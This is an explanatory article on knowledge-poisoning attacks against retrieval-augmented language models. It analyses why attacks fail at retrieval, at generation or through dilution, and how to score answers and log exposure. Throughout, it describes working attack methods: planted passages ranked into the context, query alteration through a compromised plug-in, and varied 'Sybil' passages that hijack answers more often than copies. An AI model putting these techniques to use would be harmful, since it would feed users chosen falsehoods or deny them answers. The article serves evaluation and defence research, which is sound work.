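# Why poisoned context fails to change a language model's answer: retrieval, generation and dilution limits

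## How retrieval poisoning works and the three ways it fails

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives a question together with passages from a document collection to help answer it. On its own, the model can draw only on its training data, which stop at some date and have gaps. The retrieved passages add newer or more specialised text. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) lists Bing Search, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity among the products that work this way.

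Anyone who can add a document to the collection that a model retrieves from, or edit one already there, can get text into the model's input without changing the model itself. Security researchers call this knowledge poisoning or retrieval poisoning. The false text may be an edit to Wikipedia, a web page that a crawler will pick up, or a file that an insider adds to a company archive. Research on it has grown quickly. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classified 64 attack papers, 42 of which describe attacks that begin with planted content.

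Poisoning often fails. The false text may never have reached the model, the model may have received it and still answered correctly, or truthful passages in the same context may have outweighed it. These failures are hard to tell apart from outside because a test log may show the same correct answer in each case, but they have very different implications for the next attack.

### From question to answer

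Suppose an assistant answers questions from a copy of an encyclopaedia, and someone asks it, "When did the Golden Gate Bridge open?" The right answer is 1937.

The index is built long before the question arrives. Software first cuts the encyclopaedia into short passages. For one test, Zou and colleagues cut a 2018 copy of English Wikipedia into about 21 million passages of 100 words each. An encoder then converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

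When the question comes in, the retriever (the component that ranks and fetches passages) converts it into an embedding too and compares it with every passage in the index. The score of a passage T for a question Q is Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T)), where f_Q and f_T are the encoders for questions and passages and Sim is a measure of closeness such as the dot product. The retriever keeps the k passages with the highest scores. For the bridge question with k = 5, it might return two passages on the opening ceremony and one each on the construction, the tolls, and another bridge across the same bay.

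Software then pastes the five passages and the question into a prompt template, usually with an instruction to answer only from the passages and to say so if they don't contain the answer. The generator, which is the language model, processes the whole prompt and outputs "1937".

The ranking step doesn't check whether passages are true. A passage that gives 1947 as the year the bridge opened can score as high as one that gives 1937, because both are about the same thing. The top k has a fixed number of places, so a false passage that gets in pushes a truthful one out, and vice versa. Deployed systems often add more stages. Xu and colleagues count six stages from the raw sources to the delivery of the final answer, including a reranking step that can reorder or drop candidates before they reach the model.

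### What the attacker needs

Most later work makes the same assumptions about the attacker as Zou and colleagues. The attacker chooses target questions and, for each, a target answer, which is the wrong answer they want the model to give (here, 1947). They can insert n poisoned passages per question into the collection, but they cannot read the collection, query the generator or see the generator's parameters. In the black-box setting, they also cannot query the retriever or see its parameters. In the white-box setting, they have the retriever's parameters, which is realistic when the system uses a published retriever. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of target questions on which the model gives the target answer.

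Zou and colleagues derive two requirements from this goal. The retrieval condition is that the poisoned passage must be among the k passages that the retriever returns. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, 2025) treats this condition as necessary and bases its defence on it, placing a filter between the retriever and the model. The generation condition is that the model gives the target answer when the poisoned passage is its only context. This is a proxy for the attacker's actual aim, which is to get the target answer when the model also sees whatever else the retriever returns. Zou and colleagues argue that a passage that works alone is more likely to work alongside others. That is plausible, but such a passage can still fail when the other passages dilute its effect.

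Their comparison attacks rarely succeeded when they met only one of the two conditions. On Natural Questions (NQ), a standard set of questions with a Wikipedia collection, a planted text that just repeated the question satisfied the retrieval condition perfectly but produced the target answer on only 3% of questions. A string optimised to steer a language model, but not for retrieval, never reached the context, and the model gave the target answer on 2% of questions.

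PoisonedRAG meets both conditions at once. Zou and colleagues tested it on NQ, HotpotQA (questions that need facts from more than one passage) and MS-MARCO (questions over web documents), with collections of 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million passages. They drew 100 questions with short factual answers from each dataset, in ten rounds of ten. For each question, they added five poisoned passages to the collection, and the model received five retrieved passages. In the black-box setting, with Google's PaLM 2 as the generator, the ASR was 97% on NQ, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS-MARCO. Without an attack, the same system answered 70%, 80% and 83% of the questions correctly.

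The tests covered PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA-2 and Vicuna, none of which is close to the current state of the art. The models' age may matter less than the set-up, however. There were five poisoned passages for five places in the context, so an attack that retrieves well fills it. On NQ, an average of 4.8 of the five retrieved passages were poisoned. The model had almost nothing else to read, so the 97% is weak evidence of what happens when one false passage sits among several true ones. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits its attack, *CorruptRAG*, to one poisoned text per question, on the grounds that this is more feasible for an attacker and harder to notice.

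### PIDP-Attack and the three regimes

The names for the three kinds of failure come from *PIDP-Attack* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, March 2026). Its experiments used the same three datasets and eight open-weight models, among them Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The retriever was Contriever, which is public, widely used and also the default in *PoisonedRAG*. The default budget was again n = k = 5, and each experiment ran ten rounds of ten questions. The model was instructed to answer strictly from the context and otherwise to say "I don't know".

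In *PIDP-Attack*, the attacker plants passages and also alters the user's query on its way to the system, for instance through a compromised plug-in. The altered query makes the retriever more likely to return the planted passages and directs the model to a different question from the one the user asked. Most poisoning attacks leave the query alone. Xu and colleagues therefore list *PIDP-Attack* as planted content with a secondary attack on the retrieval step, and *PoisonedRAG* as planted content only.

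At the default budget, the combined attack had an ASR of at least 89% for every model and dataset. Wang and colleagues also ran PoisonedRAG on the same eight models, and its ASR on NQ was still between 80% and 100%. So newer models, at least open-weight ones, are still vulnerable to poison that fills the whole context. The combined-attack figures are limited because each dataset had a single fixed target question, so its hundred user questions all test the same target answer. The PoisonedRAG runs had a separate target for each question.

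Wang and colleagues describe the three regimes in words. They base the description on runs with three of the smaller models, varying n from one to five and k from one to ten.

The paper calls an attack *retrieval-limited* when poisoned passages do not reliably enter the top k. It links this to small n and noisier collections, citing MS-MARCO at n = 1, where the ASR stayed below 50%. It calls an attack *generation-limited* when the passages are retrieved but the model ignores them, because it has strong prior knowledge or follows its instructions rigidly. Some models refused under every attack. An attack is *dilution-limited* when each poisoned passage loses influence as k grows. For example, the ASR for Qwen2.5-7B on MS-MARCO fell from 97% at k = 5 to 82% at k = 10.

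The three categories are useful but loosely defined in places. Wang and colleagues judge retrieval by an F1 score, which combines the share of the context that is poisoned with the share of the poisoned passages that were retrieved. The highest possible score depends on n and k, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the poison was kept out. "Generation-limited" covers two different mechanisms, because a model may produce the right answer from its training or may resist injected instructions. A better-written false passage will affect these two cases differently. The attack also puts an instruction in the altered query, so some generation failures may come from the instruction rather than the false passages. Someone testing poisoning without such an instruction can reuse the three categories but not the reported rates.

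Others had made similar observations without using these names. *CPA-RAG* (2025) gives three causes for its own failed attacks: clean documents that override the poison, especially when they outnumber it; correct answers that the model has memorised; and poisoned texts that contain the correct answer by mistake. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (October 2026) reports that the model's memory or clean passages beside the poison tend to override the blunt contradictions in PoisonedRAG's passages. Judging by its title, the paper studies poisoning with a single document, which probably explains much of the contrast with the 80% to 100% that Wang and colleagues measured with five planted passages.

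The preprint of *PoisonedRAG* also has an appendix on failures, and it shows why the categories need clearer definitions. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) attribute some failures to retrieval, because the retriever did not fetch all the poisoned passages and clean ones took the remaining places. In the example they print, however, GPT-4 received one poisoned passage and one clean passage with the right answer, and it answered correctly. Since the retriever did deliver a poisoned passage, dilution describes this failure better, unless GPT-4 already knew the answer. The other cause they give, which *CPA-RAG* also found, is a poisoned passage that reveals the correct answer. This kind of failure looks like resistance in the model but comes from a flaw in the poisoned passage.

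### Definitions that a test can check

Wang and colleagues leave the regimes in words. The formal definitions that follow are new here and not theirs.

Call a question *exposed* if at least one poisoned passage reaches the model. The share of questions for which this happens is the exposure rate, P(exposed). Every question is either exposed or not, so the success rate splits exactly into two parts:

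ASR = P(exposed) × P(target answer given exposed) + P(not exposed) × P(target answer given not exposed)

This is the law of total probability, so it assumes nothing about how models work. A tester needs only a log of which passages each prompt contained and what the model answered. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026) measures retrieval and generation separately. It records whether the poison reached the top k, at what rank and by what margin, and separately whether the model gave the manipulated answer or abstained.

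The last term is the background rate, which is how often the model gives the target answer for reasons unrelated to the poison. It is usually small. In Zou and colleagues' NQ test, the steering string that never reached the context still had an ASR of 2%, which can only be background. But the rate depends on the target answer. In one of Wang and colleagues' comparison attacks, the retriever hardly ever fetched the planted passages, and the ASR was zero on NQ and MS-MARCO but 4% to 8% on HotpotQA. The HotpotQA target in their list is "yes", which models write for many reasons.

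The formula isolates retrieval failures but lumps the other two together, because P(target answer given exposed) is low both when the model disregards the poison and when clean passages outweigh it. To separate those, the evaluator has to control the context. In a forced-exposure test the evaluator bypasses the retriever and places chosen passages in the prompt. Let m be the number of poisoned passages among the k that the model sees. Then:

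- An attack is retrieval-limited if P(exposed) is low.
- It is generation-limited if the target answer is rare even when the context holds only poison (m = k).
- It is dilution-limited if the target answer is common when m = k and becomes less common as clean passages join the context while m stays the same.

A test of dilution needs to hold m fixed. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, raising k from one to five at n = 5 lets in more poison as well as more clean text, so the curve mixes two effects. Zou and colleagues came closer to a dilution test by setting the number of poisoned passages among five. The ASR on NQ rose from 48% with one poisoned passage to 100% with five. But each added poisoned passage also replaced a clean one, so we can't tell whether the rise came from repeating the lie or removing the truth.

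Clean passages can defeat an attack through displacement or dilution. In displacement, they outrank the poison and keep it out of the top k. This counts as a retrieval limit because the model never reads the false text. Dilution can occur only when the model receives the poison and the clean passages together.

"Low", "rare" and "common" have no natural cut-offs, so any threshold a tester picks is a convention. The regimes can also overlap, as when a retriever misses most of the poison and the rest fails to change the generator's answer. A low ASR also doesn't mean that the other answers were correct. *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (2026) found models that gave the target answer almost equally often but differed widely in how often they declined to answer or gave a different wrong answer.

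### Three failures with the same score

The following numbers are invented. Three assistants are each asked 100 questions, including the bridge question. The attacker plants one poisoned passage per question (n = 1), the model sees five passages per question (k = 5), and each assistant has an ASR of 9%. The evaluator then runs forced-exposure tests on all 100 questions.

| | Retrieval-limited | Generation-limited | Dilution-limited |
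|---|---|---|---|
| Questions exposed | 10 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Target answer when exposed | 8 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 9 of 90 |
| Target answer when not exposed | 1 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| ASR | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Forced: one poisoned passage alone | 85 of 100 | 12 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| Forced: one poisoned, four clean | 80 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 10 of 100 |

For the retrieval-limited assistant, the formula gives 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.011, or 9%. On the bridge question, the passage with 1947 ranks thirtieth and never reaches the model, so the answer is 1937. The generator offers hardly any protection. If a better-placed attack raised the exposure rate to 90% and nothing else changed, the ASR would be about 72%. The natural run alone is weak evidence for this because it exposed the model to the poison on only ten questions, and 8 successes out of 10 are compatible with a true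 rate from about 44% to 97%. A retrieval-limited attack always produces few exposed cases, so the forced test is needed to estimate the success rate after exposure.

The generation-limited assistant receives the false passage, but the sum is again 9% (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0). It still answers 1937, even when the passage with 1947 is the only one it is given. One passage might not be enough to change the answer, so the evaluator also tries five poisoned passages and no clean ones. This produces the target answer on 14 questions, so adding more poison of this kind barely helps. The test doesn't identify the cause. The model may have learned the correct date in training, or the passages may be badly written.

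In the natural run, the dilution-limited assistant has the same exposure as the generation-limited one and the same 9 target answers in 90. The forced tests distinguish them. When the dilution-limited model is given only the false passage, it produces the target answer on 85 of the 100 questions, including 1947 for the bridge. That count falls to 55 with one clean passage added, 34 with two, and 10 with four. The encyclopaedia's own passages protect the model, but only while the retriever keeps finding them.

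## Scoring the answers: correct, hijacked, refused or otherwise wrong

The three invented assistants each have an ASR of 9%, which doesn't describe the other 91 of their 100 answers. An assistant that answers "1937" to all 91 of those questions has the same ASR as one that declines to answer them.

A defence can achieve a low attack success rate (ASR) by refusing to answer, because a refusal lowers the ASR as much as a correct answer does. Yingyan HE's master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (2026), tested layered defences on a system that answers questions about UK building rules. Most of the defences met the thesis's target for a low ASR. Those that checked the finished answer against its cited evidence did so by refusing 69% to 80% of the poisoned questions, and they lowered accuracy on clean questions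 by up to 74 points. The thesis covers one system and one model, but refusals affect the ASR in the same way in any test. Papers on attacks also often group refusals with correct answers. *Logic Hijacking of RAG*, for example, counts refusals, answers that don't endorse the target and unreadable outputs as one kind of failure.

### Four outcomes

Donghyun Lee and Juntae Kim separate these cases in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (July 2026). Their evaluator puts every answer into one of four categories. For the bridge question, these are:

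- Correct: the answer matches an accepted form of the right answer ("1937").
- Hijack: the answer matches the target answer ("1947").
- Abstention: the model declines to answer ("unknown").
- Drift: the model gives some other wrong answer ("1933").

Let ŷ be the model's answer after the evaluator lowercases it and removes articles and punctuation. Let G be the set of accepted right answers, T the set of accepted forms of the target answer, and A the set of phrases that count as declining. The answer is correct if ŷ is in G, a hijack if ŷ is in T but not in G, an abstention if ŷ is in A, and drift if ŷ is in none of these sets. The shares of answers in the four categories add up to 100%, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the hijack share.

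Drift is the least familiar of the four outcomes. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) includes an example question asking for a festival in the Indian state of Jharkhand associated with cattle worship. The right answer is Sohrai and the attacker wanted Pongal, but the model answered "Govatsa Dwadashi". The poison may have confused the model, or the model might have been wrong anyway. To find out which, a tester needs the model's answer to the same question without the poison.

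### The benchmark and its three conditions

Lee and Kim's main test has 2,982 questions from NQ and HotpotQA, with six poisoned passages for each. All six support the same target answer in different words, as if several sources agreed. "Sybil" is the security term for one party posing as many. The collection is a copy of Wikipedia split into 21 million passages, and each model receives ten passages per question. The five models are Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4o-mini. They date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not carry over to current models.

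Each model answers each question under three conditions. In the clean condition, it gets the ten passages that the retriever would normally return. In the attack condition, the evaluator adds the six poisoned passages to the retriever's candidates, and a reranker picks the final ten. This is easier for the attacker than a real attack because the poisoned passages skip the first search through the whole collection. With the E5 retriever, at least one poisoned passage reached the model on 91.9% of questions, and the average context contained 3.75 poisoned passages.

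In the third condition, forced exposure, the context contains six poisoned passages, two that support the correct answer and two filler passages, placed according to a fixed rule. The conflict between false and true evidence is therefore the same for every model.

These are the results for two of the models with the E5 retriever, as percentages of all answers:

| Model | Condition | Correct | Hijack | Abstention | Drift |
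|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Clean | 46.7 | 1.2 | 20.4 | 31.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Attack | 34.9 | 17.6 | 14.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Forced exposure | 18.9 | 21.2 | 36.0 | 23.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Clean | 44.9 | 0.5 | 27.0 | 27.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Attack | 32.8 | 15.1 | 19.3 | 32.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Forced exposure | 18.4 | 21.0 | 19.5 | 41.0 |

Across the five models and two retrievers, abstention and drift together made up 47% to 66% of answers under attack. Lee and Kim emphasise this figure because ASR and accuracy alone don't show how those answers divide. The attack did not cause this high share, which was 52% to 71% in the clean condition and fell under attack for every pairing of model and retriever. For Qwen2.5-72B with E5, it fell from 52.1% to 47.4%. Drift rose slightly and abstention fell, probably because the poison supplied an answer to some questions that the model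 would otherwise have declined.

Strict scoring accounts for part of the high clean figure. The evaluator requires an exact match, and accepting any answer that contains the right one raises accuracy by 4.6 to 13.4 points. One author also relabelled 250 clean answers that the evaluator had scored as drift. In 15.2% of them, the model had given the right answer but the software had failed to extract it. Without GPT-OSS-120B, that share was 8.0%.

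### The same hijack rate with different failures

Under forced exposure, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B have almost the same hijack rate, at 21.2% and 21.0%, so they are equally robust by ASR alone. But Qwen2.5-72B abstains on 36.0% of questions, compared with 19.5% for GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B more often drifts, meaning it gives a wrong answer that the attacker hadn't chosen. It does this on 41.0% of questions, compared with 23.8% for Qwen2.5-72B.

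Some or all of this contrast may come from the test settings. GPT-OSS-120B writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Lee and Kim capped its output at 256 tokens (word fragments). It hit the cap before finishing on 14.3% to 23.3% of the NQ and HotpotQA questions, depending on the run, and the evaluator scored these truncated outputs as drift. Subtracting them from its 41.0% drift rate leaves roughly 18% to 27%, compared with 19% to 24% for the other four models, so the cap could explain the whole excess. With a larger limit, some of the truncated outputs might also have ended in abstentions, which would narrow the gap in abstention rates. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that GPT-OSS-120B itself tends to drift.

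The output cap doesn't affect a comparison within Qwen2.5-72B, whose answers weren't truncated. Between the attack condition and forced exposure, its hijack rate rises only from 17.6% to 21.2%, while abstention rises from 14.2% to 36.0% and correct answers fall from 34.9% to 18.9%. The extra poison mostly made the model abstain more often, which ASR doesn't measure. GPT-4o-mini's hijack rate also stays almost level (21.7% and 22.2%), while its abstention rate doubles from 21.5% to 42.8%.

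The extra poison achieved almost nothing if the attacker wanted to spread a particular falsehood, but it worked well if the aim was to make the assistant useless on a topic. A rise in abstentions also does not prove that the model detected a conflict between its sources. The shared prompt includes an example whose answer is "Unknown", and *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that models often decline questions they can answer when the prompt offers that option.

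Moving to forced exposure also raises the number of poisoned passages from an average of 3.75 to six, fixes their positions, and guarantees two passages with the correct answer, all at once. Lee and Kim chose the 6:2:2 mix in advance and tested no other, so their results can't show how outcomes would change with fewer poisoned passages or more truthful ones.

### Following each question from clean to poisoned

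Totals for each condition don't show changes that cancel out. If ten questions go from abstention to hijack and ten others go from correct to abstention, the abstention rate stays the same. A tester can find these changes by pairing each question's answers before and after poisoning and counting each combination, such as correct to hijack. With four possible outcomes before and four after, the table has sixteen cells.

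The most informative row starts from the questions that the model answered correctly on clean passages, since those are the answers an attack can spoil. Lee and Kim publish this row for forced exposure. With the E5 retriever, the initially correct answers ended up as follows, in percent:

| Model | Still correct | Hijack | Abstention | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 30.4 | 26.2 | 31.4 | 12.0 |
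| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.5 | 21.0 | 46.4 | 10.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 29.1 | 26.6 | 17.3 | 27.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.9 | 26.9 | 39.0 | 11.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.7 | 22.0 | 41.0 | 15.3 |

Every model lost at least two thirds of its correct answers, and only 27% to 38% of the lost answers became hijacks. The ASR therefore leaves out most of the lost answers in this condition. Unlike the 47% to 66% figure, these numbers exclude questions the model was already failing.

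The row and the totals together show where the hijacks came from. Qwen2.5-72B answered 46.7% of questions correctly when clean, and 26.2% of those became hijacks, or 12.2% of all questions. Its total hijack rate was 21.2%. The other 9.0%, about four hijacks in ten, came from questions it hadn't answered correctly when clean. On those questions, the attack still succeeded, but it replaced a refusal or a mistake with the attacker's chosen falsehood, so the user didn't lose a correct answer.

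Under forced exposure, the model answered 18.9% of all questions correctly, including 14.2% that it had also answered correctly before. On the remaining 4.7%, it had failed before the evaluator added six false passages and succeeded afterward. The likely reason is that forced exposure also guarantees two passages with the right answer, whereas the retriever sometimes finds none.

Forced exposure adds poison but also removes most of the passages the model had in the clean run, so some answers may have changed only because those passages were missing. A cleaner comparison would replace the six poisoned passages with six harmless ones and keep the rest of the context identical. For a system in use, where nobody controls the mix of passages, the relevant table shows how answers change from the clean run to the natural attack.

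### Copies and varied passages

Testers often plant several passages per question, and their wording can change the hijack rate more than the choice of model does. Lee and Kim compared six near-identical copies of a passage with six varied passages that support the same target answer. They tested one model, Qwen2.5-72B, on 500 questions under forced exposure.

| Six poisoned passages | Correct | Hijack | Abstention | Drift |
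|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-identical copies | 16.4% | 4.0% | 38.2% | 41.4% |
| Varied passages | 19.2% | 22.8% | 30.8% | 27.2% |

The copies produced the target answer on 20 questions and the varied passages on 114, a difference of 18.8 points (95% confidence interval 15.4 to 22.4). But the model also gave slightly fewer correct answers with the copies than with the varied passages. The low ASR therefore doesn't mean that the copies were harmless, because the model mostly declined or gave some other wrong answer.

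Lee and Kim suggest that varied passages look like independent evidence, which fits the result. Another possible explanation is that six different passages give the attacker more chances to include a convincing one than six copies of the same passage. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also compared varied passages only with nearly identical copies, so the cases in between are untested. A tester who plants copies and finds a low ASR should at least repeat the test with varied text before concluding that the model resists the attack.

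Errors in the poison also affect the scores. If a passage supports a different wrong answer from the one on record, an answer that follows the passage counts as drift. Lee and Kim found many such mismatches while building the benchmark and changed the recorded target in about a third of the groups in an earlier pool. They then checked 100 groups from the released set by hand. Of these, 76 met their strict standard for supporting the target, 92 did so in most of their passages, and 4 were defective. Across the models, the forced hijack rate averaged 3.6 points higher on the 76 good groups than on the full set, and for Qwen2.5-72B it was 7.7 points higher. The published hijack rates are therefore probably somewhat too low.

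### How string matching misleads

To sort answers into the four categories, an evaluator needs a rule for recognising the target answer. The usual rule in this field is substring matching, which counts a hijack whenever the target answer appears anywhere in the output. It is repeatable and easy to run, and it is accurate enough when most answers are short and most attacks succeed. In a study of failed attacks, the true hijack rate is low, so a few false matches can make up much of the measured rate.

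Very short target answers cause the most obvious errors. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* gives the example of the target "no", which appears inside "I do not know", so the rule counts that refusal as a hijack.

*PIDP-Attack* probably contains a milder case. Wang and colleagues used the fixed target answers "yes" for HotpotQA, "Amanda Seyfried" for NQ and "March 15" for MS-MARCO. One of their comparison attacks alters the user's query but plants no poison. Its ASR was 0% for all eight models on NQ and MS-MARCO, and between 1% and 22% on HotpotQA, probably because ordinary answers sometimes contain the word "yes" but hardly ever contain the name of a particular actress. Wang and colleagues do not draw this inference themselves.

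The inference may not apply to the whole 22%. The attack's target on HotpotQA is a yes-or-no question, so some models may have tried to answer it and guessed "yes". Such guesses can't explain the 4% to 8% that another comparison attack scored there with unaltered queries and almost no retrieved poison. That range is a fair estimate of the rate of accidental matches, and the altered query may account for the higher figures, such as 17% for Llama 3.3 70B and 22% for Qwen2-7B. A tester can measure the accidental matches directly by running the clean system and searching its answers for the target. Choosing targets that are unlikely to appear by accident also helps.

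Longer answers raise a different problem, because a model may mention the target answer in order to reject it. To measure how often this happens, Dahal and Xiong ran PoisonedRAG against Llama-3-8B on 100 HotpotQA and 100 NQ questions, with five passages in the context. They scored the same saved answers twice, once by substring matching and once with a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, which judged whether the answer endorsed the target. Even with clean passages, substring matching found "hijacks" on 17 of the HotpotQA questions and 2 of the NQ questions.

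With one poisoned passage per HotpotQA question, substring matching found 60 hijacks and the judge found 35. Dahal and Xiong then added their version of TrustRAG, a defence that filters suspicious passages and tries to resolve conflicts between the remaining passages and the model's own knowledge. Substring matching still found 60 hijacks, but the judge found only 11. They read the 20 answers that matched only with the defence and found that in 14 of them, the model had named the target answer while questioning or rejecting the evidence for it. The judge was uncertain about another 10 defended answers, so the true count may be above 11, but it is probably far below 60.

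Substring matching can also miss real hijacks, for instance when the target is "March 15" and the model writes "the 15th of March". In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, the black-box version of PoisonedRAG had an attack success rate of 58% on MS-MARCO by substring matching, 69% by a language-model judge and 73% by human reading. *InceptionRAG* (2026) also searches for paraphrases of the target answer. This catches more hijacks, but it can still count an answer that rejects the target as a hijack.

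Some answers contain both the right answer and the target, such as "Sources give 1937 or 1947" for the bridge. Plain substring matching scores this as a hijack. HE's thesis would count it as a failed attack, because the right value is present. Lee and Kim's evaluator uses whichever answer comes first, so it scores this one as correct. *PURPOSE* (2026), which studies how models settle conflicts between sources, puts such answers in a category called "both" and counts them towards the ASR. It also describes targets that include the right answer within a longer phrase. For these, a rule that checks for the right answer first will score a clear hijack as a failed attack. None of these conventions is wrong, but ASRs based on different ones aren't comparable. Giving mixed answers a fifth label avoids having to choose between the conventions.

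### How far to trust a judge model

Most of these errors come from ignoring what the answer means, so many recent papers use a language model as the judge. For ordinary answers, the judges agree well with people. In *ToxicRAG* (2026), the judge's verdicts differed from the majority vote of three human annotators on 15 of 300 answers. A manual review of 150 verdicts in *Logic Hijacking of RAG* found 98.0% accurate.

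Agreement is lower on contested answers. Dahal and Xiong had people label 100 outputs, chosen to include many on which the scoring methods disagreed. Of the 95 with a target answer, the judge was uncertain about 26 and matched the human label on 64 of the other 69. It did about as well at recognising abstentions, matching 67 of 71 decided cases, but much worse at recognising correct answers, matching 50 of 68. Four-way scoring by such a judge is therefore least reliable at separating correct answers from drift.

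Changing the scoring method doesn't always change the conclusion. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) rescored its main comparison with a judge and got different values but the same pattern, with its defence still ahead of the baseline. In Dahal and Xiong's NQ test with one poisoned passage, however, the ranking of two defences reversed. By substring matching, TrustRAG had 46 hijacks and a defence that combines keywords from separately processed passages had 42. By judge scoring, TrustRAG had 7 and the keyword defence had 20. The scoring rule probably matters most when a defence makes the model write long explanations, because those are the answers that name the target without endorsing it.

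Rescoring is possible only if the log contains the complete answers. An early version of Dahal and Xiong's software saved only the first line of each final answer from the keyword defence. On the HotpotQA questions with one poisoned passage, substring matching found 23 hijacks in these first lines and 60 in the full answers, which Dahal and Xiong later recovered from the raw logs.

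## Checking whether the poison was retrieved

An attack may have a low hijack rate because the model never received the false text. Testers should save the final prompt and complete answer for each question so they can check whether the prompt contained the false text. The answer's citations are not enough to check this, because a model can use a passage without citing it.

### What to log

The tester counts the poisoned passages (m) in each question's saved prompt. The exposure rate is the share of questions where m is at least 1. The average of m is also worth reporting, but it can't replace the exposure rate, because an average of one could mean one poisoned passage on every question, or five on a fifth of the questions and none on the rest.

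The retriever's scores show how close the poison came. Pereira and colleagues, in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, record the score margin, which is the score of the best poisoned passage minus that of the best clean one. A positive margin means that the poison ranks first, but it can reach the model from a lower rank too. Let s be the highest score of any poisoned passage and c_k the score of the kth-best clean passage. If the retriever ranks by score alone and there are no ties, then:

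a question is exposed if and only if s > c_k

Only clean passages can outrank the highest-ranked poisoned passage, so it misses the top k only when at least k clean passages rank above it. The rule therefore holds for any number of planted passages.

Suppose the five best clean passages for the bridge question score 0.82, 0.79, 0.75, 0.71 and 0.68 (invented numbers). A passage with 1947 that scores 0.70 is 0.12 below the best clean passage, but at k = 5 it still takes fifth place and displaces the passage at 0.68. At k = 3 it would miss the cutoff of 0.75 by 0.05. That gap offers little protection, because a slightly different wording of the question could close it. Gaps are comparable only within one retriever, since different retrievers score on different scales.

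Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, measured how far poisoned passages were from the retrieval cutoff, using 600 newsgroup posts and k = 5. They planted passages for one set of questions and then asked other questions as well. Across five versions of the test, the poison was retrieved for 75% to 88% of its intended questions, one to three of the eight other questions on the same topic (12% to 38%), and none of 40 unrelated ones. A tester who looked only at the median gap would miss the same-topic retrievals, because for the median same-topic question the best poisoned passage fell 0.034 to 0.093 short of the cutoff.

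Poison can also fail to reach the context because it isn't searchable yet. Xu, Zhou and colleagues simulated a system that checks new documents before it adds them to the search results. With an error-free checker, the system returned no poison. Their real detector caught 125 of 128 poisoned documents of the type they had designed it for, but only 4 of 64 of another type. Before crediting the retriever with keeping the poison out, a tester should confirm that the poison was in the live index when the question was asked.

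### What the F1 scores in *PIDP-Attack* show

The F1 score that Wang and colleagues report instead of an exposure rate is the harmonic mean of m/k and m/n, which simplifies to:

F1 = 2m / (n + k)

Since m can't exceed n or k, even a perfect retriever would score no more than this:

| n (planted) | k (shown) | Highest m | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 0.571 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 0.750 |
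| 4 | 5 | 4 | 0.889 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.000 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 0.667 |

The paper's example of a retrieval-limited attack is MS-MARCO with n = 1 and k = 5, where F1 was below 30% and the ASR below 50%. With one planted passage, F1 is at most one third, which it reaches on questions where that passage is retrieved, and it is zero on all others. The exposure rate is therefore three times the average F1, so an F1 below 30% could still mean that the passage was retrieved for almost 90% of questions.

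Elsewhere in the paper, Wang and colleagues report an ASR of about 30% at this setting. Exposure must have been at least about 30%, because the target answer, "March 15", hardly ever appears by accident. If exposure was close to 30%, the model gave the target answer almost every time the poison was in its context, and the attack was retrieval-limited. If exposure was 85%, the model gave the target answer on only about a third of the exposed questions, and most of the failure came after retrieval. The published bound is consistent with both cases, so it doesn't show which one occurred. The logs that Wang and colleagues released for each query could show this.

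The same ceiling on F1 makes their results for larger n harder to interpret. On NQ and HotpotQA, two planted passages were enough for an ASR above 95%. On MS-MARCO, it climbed steadily from about 30% at n = 1 to over 90% at n = 5. Wang and colleagues attribute the climb mainly to a better chance that some poison enters the context, citing the rise in F1 with n. But the highest possible F1 triples between n = 1 and n = 5 even if that chance stays the same. Extra poisoned passages also displace clean ones and repeat the false claim, and either effect could raise the ASR.

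F1 is also misleading when k varies. With n fixed at 5, a perfect retriever's F1 rises from 0.333 at k = 1 to 1 at k = 5, then falls to 0.667 at k = 10. Wang and colleagues mention a rise and fall in F1 on MS-MARCO as a sign of dilution, but the formula produces that shape even when the retriever's ability to find the poison doesn't change.

At the default n = k = 5, F1 is simply m/5, so multiplying it by five gives the average number of poisoned passages in the context:

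| Attack | NQ | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 4.8 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| PIDP-Attack | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Fixed passages not written for any question | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

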